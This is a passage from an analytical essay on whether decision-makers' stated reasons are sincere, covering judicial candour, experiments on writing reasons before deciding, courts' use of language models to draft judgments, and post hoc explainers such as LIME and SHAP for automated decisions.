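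The trial judge ordered Ross to answer questions under oath, but the Supreme Court blocked the order in October 2018, and he never testified. The main authority for protecting officials from such questioning is Frankfurter's opinion in *United States v. Morgan*, a 1941 case about livestock agents' fees, written two years before *Chenery*. Lawyers in *Morgan* had asked the Secretary of Agriculture how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. If courts routinely allowed such questions, senior officials would spend much of their time as witnesses, and their staff might become less willing to give frank advice. The experiments on what people know about their own choices also suggest that honest witnesses might be wrong about their reasons.

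*Overton Park* limits officials' protection from being questioned about their reasoning. If an official gave reasons when he made the decision, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning him. If he gave none, questioning him may be the only way to review the decision. An official who writes plausible reasons on time therefore gains some protection against anyone finding out whether those were his actual reasons.

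### Must judges believe what they write?

Nobody questions judges about their opinions either, so a judge's duty to mean what she writes depends largely on her own conscience. David Shapiro, a Harvard law professor, defended such a duty in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987). He argued that honesty supports every other limit on judges' power, since a statute can hardly restrain a judge who privately reads it one way and publishes a different reading. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, thought that arguments from good consequences could not fully explain why a judge should not lie. He offered an argument that runs roughly as follows:

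1. Judges must have sufficient reasons for their decisions, because the state enforces those decisions against people who may never have agreed to go to court.
2. They must publish those reasons, so that the people affected can understand and test them.
3. Publishing reasons achieves this only if the judges believe them.
4. Judges therefore have a duty to believe the reasons they give, except in extraordinary cases.

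Most theories of judging can accept step 1, since it leaves open what counts as a good reason and does not require the best one. Step 2 has exceptions, such as juries and the quick rulings that judges make on evidence during a trial. Step 3 is the most doubtful, because readers can test an argument whether or not its author believes it. If the official's argument about the two days is bad, the claimant can show this without knowing what he thinks of it. But if he never believed the argument, refuting it gives him no reason to change his mind. A judge who privately thinks an argument is weak also knows where the weakness is, and she hides it from the losing party by presenting the argument as sound.

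Schwartzman's duty of sincerity does not require the stated reasons to be the ones that decided the case, as long as the judge believes they are good enough to decide it. Schwartzman counts a judge as sincere if she intends to say what she says and believes that it is true. In his example, three judges agree on the result of an appeal. One believes that either of two grounds would be enough, and he prefers the ground that extends the law in a direction he likes. His colleagues reject that ground, so he writes the opinion on the other. He is sincere, although he has left out the reason he found most compelling.

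Candour requires more than sincerity, though writers disagree about how much more. Schwartzman describes a narrower sense, in which a judge must say enough to avoid knowingly misleading anyone, and a broader one, in which she must disclose everything she thinks relevant. He uses a story about Saint Athanasius to show that a sincere statement can fail to be candid even in the narrower sense. Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them. He had said nothing false, but he meant to mislead them.

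Frankfurter was candid only in the narrower sense in his *Chenery* opinion. He misled nobody about the ground of the decision, but he did not tell readers everything he thought relevant. Nine days before the Court announced the decision, Frankfurter (1943) wrote to Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone about a point on which they agreed: the case would have been totally different if the SEC had first turned its experience into a general rule. He had thought it wiser to indicate this in the opinion "by innuendo rather than explicitly", since the SEC might take a plain statement as a hint to issue such a rule.

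Richard Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), argues that judges have a strict but limited obligation to be candid, and that beyond it lies an ideal of candour that even the best judges do not fully achieve. The obligation is to use only arguments they believe valid, to avoid deliberately misleading readers, and to try to make clear how they could think their reasons legally adequate. The ideal also includes disclosing the moral and policy views that influenced them. Fallon once thought that Supreme Court justices who concealed such views were breaching their duty. He now thinks that they usually fall short only of the ideal, even if the views they left out decided the case.

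This seems the right standard, because judges can meet it. A judge can check whether she believes an argument, but she may be unable to find out why it convinced her. Fallon's standard does permit a lot, however. He imagines a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because a famous precedent says so, when informed readers would doubt that the precedent applies. If she believes it, she may have met her obligation while telling the losing party almost nothing useful. The requirement that reasons be adequate is needed to address such opinions, because a duty of honesty cannot.

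### When insincerity might be acceptable

Even the limited duty has critics. Mathilde Cohen's *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010) examines when legal decision-makers may lie, and argues against treating sincerity as an absolute requirement. Schwartzman lists several reasons others have given for allowing exceptions.

Judges who sit together may have to compromise to produce an opinion. The invented tribunal restores the claimant's payment because her village has a single bus route. The member who thinks a bus strike is always good cause can sign sincerely, because he believes it is good cause in her village too. The member who cared only about the short notice has a harder choice if she does not believe the published reason is enough. She can write separately, as American and English judges often do, though this means more opinions and less clarity. Some courts, including the EU's Court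 of Justice, publish a single judgment without separate opinions. Informed readers know that such a judgment states the court's position and may not reflect each judge's beliefs, so a judge who signs it without believing its reasons does not deceive them as she would by signing a personal opinion she did not believe.

Another argument is that people may not obey a controversial ruling if the court is frank about its reasons or its divisions. Stephen Ellmann, writing about how the Supreme Court achieved unanimity in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, argued that judges need not always vote for and express exactly what they believe. *Brown* is about as strong a case for an exception as anyone could find, but unanimity mostly requires silence about points of disagreement, which Fallon's obligation permits. A judge who goes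 further and asserts what she does not believe has to predict that the lie will do good and that nobody will discover it, and she is bad at predicting either. Shapiro gave weight to the cumulative harm of such exceptions, which may be invisible in any one case.

Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, wrote about "tragic choices", in which society must sacrifice one basic value to another, such as when it decides who gets a scarce medical treatment. Admitting openly that a patient will die because someone else had a better claim may damage the belief that every life matters equally. Yet the patient has more reason than almost anyone to know how the decider weighed the claims, because a mistake would kill him. A hospital or court can word its explanation carefully without inventing a medical reason when the real reason was scarcity.

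In *Beyond Candor* (1990), Scott Altman objects to introspection by judges, not to honesty. He suggests that believing the law determines their decisions makes judges more restrained, even if the belief is partly false. If they examined themselves closely and discovered how free they were, they might use that freedom. This is possible, but a judge who never asks whether she dislikes a defendant cannot correct for it. If she followed Altman's advice, her opinions would also stay sincere because she didn't know what had influenced her, so sincerity guarantees little about whether the stated reasons decided the case.

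### What valid but unfaithful reasons cost

A decision may be correct and fully supported by its stated reasons even though something else produced it. The person affected can still be worse off because the stated reasons were not what decided the case.

The most serious loss is that discrimination can go undetected. In 1987, an all-white jury in Georgia sentenced Timothy Foster, a black man, to death. Prosecutors had removed all four eligible black jurors and given race-neutral reasons, which the Georgia courts accepted. For example, the prosecutors said that one woman was divorced and too close in age to Foster, who was a teenager. She was 34, and they had accepted white jurors who were divorced or younger. Almost 20 years after the trial, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's notes, which included a list with the black jurors' names highlighted in green. The Supreme Court ruled for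 him in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). Each reason had looked acceptable on its own, and exposing them required comparisons with other jurors and documents the prosecutors had not expected Foster to see.

Unfaithful reasons can also mislead people about future decisions. Suppose the benefit official writes that two days' notice of a strike was enough, when he actually stops payments to anyone with an earlier absence. A claimant with two days' notice and a clean record may give up a case she would have won. Another, with a week's notice and an earlier absence, cannot see why a friend was treated better. The damage is smaller if a different official decides the next case and relies on the letter, because he may actually apply the rule about notice. In a system of precedent, a stated reason can therefore be a fairly good guide to later decisions even if it did not decide the first case.

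Finally, people may spend their effort attacking a reason that does not matter to the decider. The benefit claimant might collect bus timetables to prove that she had no other transport, when the official's real objection was to her earlier absence. In the census case, the Justice Department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of providing the citizenship data it said it needed, which Roberts took as a further sign that the department had little interest in the data. A similar worry applies to software if, as Babic and colleagues complain, post hoc explainers supply rationalisations.

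The rule against late reasons gives her some protection. If she proves that no other transport existed, the office cannot save its decision by raising an objection that was not in the letter. It has to decide again and tell her the objection so that she can answer it. But the official's letter did mention the earlier absence as a supporting point, so he might be able to expand on it without making a new decision. An official has the most room to do this if he lists every consideration he can think of, whether or not it influenced his decision.

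## Does it matter when the reasons are written, and by whom?

Courts rarely ask whether an official wrote his reasons before or after deciding, but the timing could change the decision. If the benefit official starts his letter while he is still undecided, he may find that he cannot name any other transport the claimant could have used, and continue her payment. If he has already decided to stop it, he is more likely to write "other transport" without naming any. If a colleague or a language model writes the letter for him, he may never notice that he cannot name any.

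### Opinions that "won't write"

Judges often say they find out whether a decision works when they write the opinion. Wald, who had seen planned opinions that "just won't write", thought the true test of a result came when one judge had to reason it out on paper, more than at the hearing or when the panel voted. The writer knows she will answer for the logic and for its effect on later cases. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, quotes Richard Posner, another federal appeals judge, who observed that reasoning can seem sound in the head but "half-baked when written down". Posner thought writing makes people read their own argument partly as an outsider would.

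This testimony comes from judges who cared a lot about writing, and we can't tell from it how often a draft changes a result. A judge probably remembers the opinion that changed her mind better than the many that went smoothly, some of which may have been wrong. Wald also admitted that appeal judges nearly always shape their material to lead towards the result.

She thought the test worked only if the writer took the text seriously. Law clerks, the young lawyers who assist American judges, write most of the short unpublished opinions, and the great majority of these take only hours or days to produce. Writing up a predetermined result in a few hours, without thinking about later cases, invites "no backward looks or self-doubt".

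### Writing before deciding

In a dissertation, Zhuang Liu tested the judges' claim through an experiment with 145 judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. They read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her bag back and ran into it, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence, which would acquit her, or excessive, which would make her guilty of manslaughter. Half of them also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day. Another court would deal with the bribe, so it had no bearing on self-defence.

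About a third of the judges went straight to the decision. Another third first had to write down the reasons that might justify each verdict. The rest had to wait at least a minute, which they could use to reread the case. These are the average sentences in years:

| What the judges did first | No mention of a bribe | The money was a bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
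| Wrote reasons for both verdicts | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Waited at least a minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The bribe clearly affected the judges who decided at once. Writing and waiting each cut its effect by about a year, almost entirely because judges who knew about the bribe became more lenient. But each group had only 20 to 27 judges, and neither reduction quite reached the usual standard of statistical significance. The differences in verdicts are even less clear, and any of them could be due to chance. Judges convicted the corrupt official more often than the ordinary robbery victim, by 15 percentage points when they decided at once and 14 when they waited, but 3 points less often when they wrote.

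Liu also tested whether writing made judges ignore everything unusual about a defendant. In a second case, a waiter whose employer owed him three months' wages stole cash from his co-workers. Half the judges read that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. The earlier theft added about a year to the average sentence whether or not the judges wrote first, and slightly less if they waited. Writing therefore seems to have weakened the influence of an irrelevant fact without changing the influence of a relevant one.

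The benefit may have come from taking more time rather than from writing reasons, since waiting worked about as well on the sentences judges imposed. The judges who decided at once spent about three and a half minutes on the robbery case, those who waited spent nearly five, and those who wrote reasons spent more than five.

The instructions also matter. In the robbery case, the writers had to argue for both verdicts, which few judgments do. This left them about 7 points less confident in their decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100, than judges who decided at once. In the theft case, the writers only had to explain why the sentence they were going to give was appropriate. This left them about 6 points more confident than judges who decided at once, although that difference was less certain. Liu's explanation is that writing exposed a conflict between feeling and law in the robbery case, which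 the theft case lacked. But the instructions may be enough to explain the results, since people who argue for only one side may well become surer of it. If so, the experiment supports asking judges to set out both cases before deciding, but is weaker evidence about the ordinary duty to defend a result.

### Following the rule or helping the person

Another experiment in the dissertation comes closer to testing the effect of order alone, because all the judges wrote reasons, either before or after deciding. In their case, a poor man was rushing his wife to hospital on his motorcycle after her waters broke when he hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. Chinese law required him to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first. A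 difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

Liu counts full compensation as the better decision because the law required it. Some people would say the judges who wrote first were just less kind. The experiment had no unsympathetic motorcyclist for comparison, so we can't tell whether writing reduced the effect of sympathy or made judges stricter with everyone.

In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments on whether having to give reasons makes judges less willing to depart from a formal rule when the rule would produce an unfair result. They point out that earlier studies of reason-giving had looked at judges' biases instead. They also examined what happens after a court bends a rule in such a "hard case". The decision creates a precedent, which may lead later judges to bend the rule in easy cases where nothing is unfair, and having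 to give reasons may strengthen or weaken that effect.

The benefit office has a separate rule that people with transport problems must telephone in advance. Suppose a claimant with such a problem couldn't call because her only telephone broke on the morning of her appointment. An official who wants to stop her payment can copy the rule into his letter. A colleague who wants to continue it has to explain why the rule should give way and how far the exception goes. The second letter is harder to write, but its conclusion may still be right. When a judge can't write an opinion that justifies a decision, the decision may be bad, or the law may not yet have the words to justify a good one.

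This effort can also be useful. The colleague may be acting on sympathy alone if she cannot say what separates this claimant from everyone else who failed to telephone. Explaining the difference would give the office a reason it can apply to the next person with a broken telephone.

### Expecting to justify a decision

A judge can feel the pressure of giving reasons even if she writes them after deciding, because she knows from the start that she will have to give them. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave students the evidence in a murder case. Students who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, and so did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. Students who were told before reading avoided this error.

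Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that expecting to justify a judgment makes people more self-critical mainly if they know this before committing themselves. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and believe that the audience is well informed and cares how they reached the judgment. People who already know the audience's view tend to shift towards it, while those who have already committed themselves tend to put the extra effort into defending their position.

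Hutcheson's hunches are therefore less worrying than they look. He wrote his reasons afterwards, but he had studied the case knowing he would have to defend the result. The danger comes later, when a judge who has chosen a result looks for support instead of objections.

The benefit also doesn't always appear. Liu cites a 2004 study in which having to give reasons did not reduce bias. In one of his own experiments, he told about half of some 50 judges that law students would discuss their decisions and reasoning without knowing who had written them, but this had no detectable effect. The judges may not have cared what the students thought, or may have felt safe because they were anonymous.

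### Giving the writing to someone else

The published version of Liu's research, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of their reasons, much as an American judge may leave an opinion to a clerk. Delegating the writing reinforced the judges' biases.

This fits the research on accountability. A judge who asks someone else to draft an opinion has normally told the writer which result to defend, so she has already committed herself. She gets back a competent text that agrees with her. She has done none of the work that might have exposed a mistake, and she may take the quality of the writing as a sign that she was right.

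A good clerk can still tell a judge that an opinion "won't write" because the reasoning doesn't support her result. A language model will usually write it anyway, as the models in Suttle and Lillis's experiments did for both sides of every appeal. The judge therefore learns very little from the fact that a model produced an opinion for that result. She could also ask it for the best objections, and it would probably supply some, but she has to think of asking.

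### The Shenzhen system

Courts in Shenzhen, China, routinely delegate the drafting of reasons to a language model. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call this arguably the first systematic use of a language model by a court to generate judicial opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect courts to keep this order however good the models become, because the judge remains responsible for the outcome.

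If the model proposed a result first, a busy judge might simply accept it, and the model would in practice be deciding the case. Having the judge decide first reduces that risk, but the model then comes in when people are most inclined to defend what they have already chosen. Liu and Li suggest that this may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed.

Their own experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence for this prediction, so it rests mainly on the behavioural research they draw on and on results such as Liu's delegation experiment. Those are good grounds for concern, but the mixed result leaves open the possibility that a judge who revises a draft carefully may catch some of what she would have caught by writing it.

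In practice the steps may overlap. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the system also analyses the facts and key issues of a case, retrieves precedents and can comment on statements during the trial. If a judge sees that analysis before making her initial decision, the model may influence both the result and the reasons, and the judgment would not show which parts came from her.

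The Shenzhen court built the system in 2024. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that it now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, from filing to document preparation. Courts in dozens more Chinese cities are due to adopt it. The Shenzhen court says its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before.

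These are the court's own figures, and they do not separate the effect of the model from changes in staffing or in the number and type of cases. The starting point is also uncertain, because Zheng's numbers imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, while the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives an average of nearly 600 a year. But if the total for 2025 is roughly right, a judge handles about three cases every working day. Many will be simple, and some may need hardly any reasoning. In the others, she has little time to check whether a fluent draft hides a weakness in her decision.

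### Rotterdam and RechtspraakGPT

Dutch courts have been more cautious. In 2025, judges at the criminal court in Rotterdam tried using AI to help write the part of a judgment that explains the sentence. According to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie, the AI helped with structure and wording but was not used to weigh the considerations or make the decision. The judges and a court lawyer checked its suggestions and changed them where necessary, and nobody entered sensitive personal information. The judges liked the efficiency and clear structure, but they thought public AI tools were of limited use, partly because of data protection, and were considering a secure internal system.

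Wording a decision is hard to separate from weighing the reasons for it. Suppose the judges have settled on 18 months in prison, and the model writes that the defendant's youth counts in his favour but the harm to the victim counts for more. If the judges discussed this, the model has only put their reasoning into words. If they never compared the two, the model has added a comparison, and they may accept it because it sounds like something they would have thought. People in the choice blindness experiment sincerely defended choices they had never made, so checking that a draft is plausible may not show whether it matches the judges' actual reasoning.

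The Dutch judiciary introduced its own language model, RechtspraakGPT, in December 2025. Staff must complete a course before using it. Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026), in *AI en rechtspraak*, report that judges and court lawyers may not use it to assess individual cases. This rules out analysing the parties' documents, weighing evidence and drafting judgments, so the kind of help tested in Rotterdam would apparently be prohibited. They suggest staff could still use it to summarise published rulings or produce standard passages in plain language.

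The restriction exists because the tool does not meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which cover systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. Beekhof and de Kluiver say the tool will probably need at least five more years to meet them. The judiciary has not rejected AI-drafted judgments in principle, and its strategy includes a large future role for AI in analysing files and preparing drafts.

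### Time saved and mistakes missed

Supporters of drafting help argue that it saves time and leaves the decision with the judge. Saving time matters in Pakistan, which had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

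Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing scored slightly better on an automated assessment that experts had validated. This is much better evidence than Shenzhen's annual totals, because chance determined which judges received the assistant.

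The training studied by Mehmood and colleagues steered judges towards using a model for limited tasks, such as improving and summarising text, and away from having it generate whole documents. The results therefore do not show what happens when a model routinely writes the reasoning. The researchers think that limited tasks are more likely to leave the judge in control. Appeal rates also cannot show whether decisions got better, because a clearer opinion may persuade someone not to appeal against a bad decision.

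Critics reply that a judge discovers that her decision is weak while writing the reasons, and that drafting help removes this step. She still chooses the result, as supporters say, but she may never test it. The claimant can challenge a letter drafted by a model only by appealing, whereas an official who discovers a gap while writing the letter can continue the claimant's payment that afternoon.

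How much is lost this way depends on what the judge would otherwise have done. If the alternative is a paragraph of stock phrases from an overworked clerk, nobody would have tested the decision anyway, and a clear draft at least gives the losing party something to answer. The loss is greatest in close cases, where careful writing is most likely to change the outcome. A court could have judges write the opinions in those cases themselves, but it cannot always identify them in advance, because a judge may not realise that a case is close until she tries to write the opinion. Wald noticed the same problem with unpublished opinions, some of which dealt with questions that earlier decisions had not clearly settled.

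Liu suggests that jurors write down their reasons before discussing the case, and that these notes never be published. The defendant would learn nothing from the notes, but writing them would make each juror find out whether she had any reasons. This is almost the reverse of the arrangement in Shenzhen, where the parties receive a full set of reasons but the judge may have written very few of them.

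A model's draft can also introduce new mistakes. Beekhof and de Kluiver imagine a dispute over a faulty car. The file shows that the car broke down soon after delivery and that the buyer telephoned the seller for advice. A model might report that the buyer complained in time, because buyers in such cases usually do, even though neither side said so. In the benefit case, a model might add that the claimant could have taken a taxi. An official writing the letter himself might have questioned whether a taxi was available.

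### Telling the parties, and keeping the thinking

Some legal scholars want judges to disclose their use of AI. A judge would say whether she had used a system, at what stage, how much of its text she kept and what part it played in her decision. More demanding proposals would also require a technical account of how the system works.

Someone who lost her case because of an argument that a model drafted would have little use for the technical account, since she can attack the argument without knowing how the model produced it. It matters more to her whether the judge asked for the draft before or after choosing the result, and whether the model introduced any facts. In a 2024 ruling, a judge in the Dutch province of Gelderland disclosed that ChatGPT had helped estimate how long some solar panels would last. Lawyers could then object that a chatbot is a poor source for such a fact. If the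 ruling had given only the number, they would not have known its source.

A judge's account of how much a model's draft influenced her is less reliable than records would be, because people are poor at identifying what influences their choices. The instructions she gave the model, its first draft and her changes would show what she contributed and when. Courts may resist handing these over, since they have long protected judges and officials from questions about how they reached a decision.

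Another objection is that a judge cannot delegate judging, even if she does so openly. Beekhof and de Kluiver, who are court lawyers, argue that if a judge relies mainly on a model's suggestion instead of her own weighing, nobody can examine the real reasoning behind the ruling. They also draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that people taking part in an argument must be able to vouch for their claims when others ask whether they are true or right. A model cannot take responsibility for the claims it produces.

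If the first part of this argument applies to every draft, it also counts against opinions judges write themselves, because a judge's real reasoning is usually hidden even when she writes every word. The second part is stronger, because someone has to take responsibility for the reasons, answer objections and change course if the objections are good. A judge can do that for a text she did not write if she has examined it well enough to believe it. If she has only checked that it reaches the right result and reads well, she is signing an argument that has not yet convinced anyone.

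American judges disagree about how far to rely on language models. According to Harvard Law School, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom thinks language models may help show how ordinary people use a word, because they learn from so much ordinary writing. But he would not ask one for the answer to the case, such as whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping", partly because of what he calls the "ick factor". Newsom would let the model contribute to the reasoning but leave the decision to the judge. The Shenzhen judge also decides the case herself, but the model supplies the reasoning afterwards.

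The benefit office could keep some of the advantage of writing while still using a model to draft its letters. Before asking for a draft, the official could write two or three sentences on why the strike was or was not good cause, and one on the best argument against his view. This would take a few minutes and might be enough to show him that he has no other transport in mind. The model could then turn his notes into a clear letter, and a reviewer could compare the letter with the notes.

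## Can an explanation generated for an automated decision justify it?

Suppose the benefit office uses software instead of an official to assess the claimant's file. The software calculates a score and stops her payment because the score is too high, and a second program generates the explanation in her letter. Nobody considered the bus strike, so nobody can honestly tell her what they thought of it. The letter could still describe the calculation accurately, and the office might hope that this counts as giving reasons.

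A scoring model's features are the facts that go into it, and a classifier is a model that sorts people into groups such as "approve" and "refuse". A score that adds up three numbers is easy to follow, but a neural network may pass thousands of features through millions of learned numbers, and even its builders usually can't tell from those numbers why it refused a particular applicant. Researchers developed post hoc explainers mainly for models like these.

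### Three explanations of one score

A score simple enough to work out by hand shows what the explainers do. Suppose the office scores everyone who misses an appointment like this:

score = 10 + 3 × (days' notice) + 30 × (earlier missed appointments) − 10 × (transport failure)

Transport failure counts as 1 if there was one and 0 if not. Payment stops at 35 points or more. The claimant had two days' notice, one earlier absence and a bus strike. Her score is 10 + 6 + 30 − 10 = 36, so her payment stops.

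LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original one for people similar to the claimant. LIME generates many variations on her file, some with more notice and some without the strike, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving the most influence to the variations closest to her real file. It reports the weights in that formula as the explanation.

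Babic and Cohen (2023) describe LIME mathematically in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*. If *f* is the original model, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. A common choice for *L* is the sum of *π*(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over the made-up files *z*, where *π*(*z*) is larger for files closer to the claimant's. Somebody has to choose how to measure closeness and how much complexity to allow, because the mathematics does not determine either. The benefit score is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights of 3, 30 and −10.

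SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the claimant's score and the average score. The calculation starts from the average and reveals her features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected score. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages the changes over every possible order. The attribution for feature *i* is

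*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the expected score once the features in the set *S* are known, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference as long as learning one feature does not change what the calculation expects of the others. The formula then reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from its average. Suppose past claimants had four days' notice, 0.2 earlier absences and 0.1 transport failures on average, which gives an average score of 27:

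| Feature | Claimant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days' notice | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 × (2 − 4) = −6 |
| Earlier missed appointments | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 30 × (1 − 0.2) = +24 |
| Transport failure | 1 | 0.1 | −10 | −10 × (1 − 0.1) = −9 |

The attributions add up to 9, which is exactly the difference between 27 and 36.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the file that would have reversed the decision. To find one, the program uses some measure of distance between files to search for a nearby file with the opposite outcome. With one day's notice the claimant would have scored 33, so the office might tell her that her payment would have continued if the notice had reached her a day later. It could equally cite the earlier absence, without which she would have scored 6 and kept her payment. Each change alters one number by one, and which is smaller depends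 on how the office compares a day with an absence. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe counterfactuals as the standard way to help people understand algorithmic decisions, partly because they take little computation and are easy to grasp.

### Disagreement and disguise

All three explanations of the claimant's score are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how the two days' notice affected it. According to LIME, more notice raises the score. SHAP gives the notice a negative value because she had less of it than most people. The counterfactual makes it look as if she lost the payment because she had one day too much notice. A claimant who received only one of these explanations would not know the others were available, and the office could choose whichever sounded best.

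Explanations of a complicated model's decisions may also be wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, found that popular explainers often disagreed about which features mattered most to the same output, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, showed that a classifier could base its decisions on race while both methods attributed them to harmless features. An office could therefore hide discrimination by sending out such an explanation with every decision.

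Babic and Cohen show how even an honest explanation can mislead. They imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their entrance test scores and college grades. A straight line approximates the network well for typical applicants but badly for unusual ones. According to the line, an applicant with a test score of 175 would need a grade average of about 3.0 to get in, but the network requires 3.4.

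LIME would normally fit a separate line for this applicant. Babic and Cohen think that makes matters worse, because applicants who compare their explanations will find that the school has given them conflicting formulas. In their example, two rejected applicants receive different lines, and each would have been admitted under the other's line. But conflicting lines can both be accurate, because the network's boundary is curved and can slope differently near different applicants. The school misleads applicants only if it presents a local description as its admissions rule, although most applicants would probably take it for one.

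### An exact account can still lack a rule

The benefit score doesn't have these problems, because the office can print the whole calculation. But like the breakdown of the loan score in Tajouri and colleagues' example, the calculation doesn't include a reason for its weights, and it doesn't show that the claimant lacked good cause.

Knowing where the weights came from might help. If the office fitted them to past decisions, some of them made by tired officials, the score predicts what its officials would probably have done. If the office fitted them to later attendance, the score predicts whether she will miss another appointment. Either prediction could be very accurate without settling whether the strike excused her this time.

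An exact account of a calculation can form part of a justification when a valid rule makes the calculation decisive. If the benefit regulations set out the three weights and the limit of 35, the office could justify its decision by citing the regulations and showing its arithmetic, much as a tax office does. The claimant could still call the regulations unfair, but she would be objecting to the rule rather than its application. The office in the example has no such regulation, only a rule about good cause and a score that somebody decided to use in place of that rule.

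Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean the defence of using a model at all, for everyone it affects. A good track record may be part of that defence. It gives the claimant some reason to think the software got her case right, but she cannot use the facts of her case to challenge that reason. Even if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, she still needs to know whether her case is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong.

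### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen argue that explainers such as LIME and SHAP supply rationalisations. They call these methods "insincere-by-design", but make clear that they do not mean software has intentions. They compare the methods to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole one morning, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, which this prisoner had not. He tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason.

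The clerk has found a pattern but does not know whether it influenced the judge. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions just as well. He can tell that a diploma is the more likely reason only because he has general knowledge of judges, which an explainer lacks. Babic and Cohen think he should have admitted that he did not know why the judge refused parole, and then said that the decision could be justified on several grounds, including the lack of a diploma.

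One reply is that judges' reasons have the same weakness, as Hutcheson's account of his hunches and the war-crimes experiment suggest. A second reply is that the law requires a justification, and that a description of the mechanism has little legal use. Babic and Cohen discuss a version of this reply by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people affected by a decision are owed reasons that "follow the rules of our community". On this view, if a bank's opaque model refuses a loan, the bank may cite the applicant's low income or poor credit score without knowing which of them led the model to refuse, as long as the facts are true and the grounds legitimate.

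Babic and Cohen answer that people need to know the motivating reasons for a decision, the ones that actually led to it, so they can plan ahead. They imagine two navy pilots flying one behind the other. When the leader slows down, the pilot behind needs to know whether the cause was thick cloud or the distance between the planes, so he can predict when it will happen again. Either would be a good reason to slow down, but if he gets the wrong one, they may crash. Similarly, a rejected borrower who spends a year raising her income will be badly served if the model rejected her for a different reason.

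They also think that software should be held to a stricter standard than judges. Nobody can require a judge to report influences she can't detect, but an organisation can often choose a model whose workings are plain, so it has less excuse for offering a substitute explanation. This is a strong argument against presenting a guess as the model's reason. It doesn't show that the model's real reason would justify the decision.

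### Who answers for the reasons

The comparison with human reasons leaves out what happens after someone gives them. The official who wrote that two days was enough time to find other transport can be made to defend that claim, and he can restore the payment if he finds he was wrong. The rule against late reasons generally holds the office to the reasons in his letter, and if Schauer is right, the official has also committed himself to applying the same reason in the next case like hers.

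A generated explanation does not commit anyone in this way. If the next claimant gets the same explanation and the opposite result, the office can reply that the fitted line described only the area around the first case. Hadfield's bank raises the same problem. The applicant's credit score may really be low, but if the bank lends to other people with the same score and similar finances, it is not applying the standard it cited. Babic and Cohen give a more serious example, in which a judge sentences black defendants harshly because of racism and cites their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each judgment looks acceptable on its own, so someone has to compare them to find the inconsistency.

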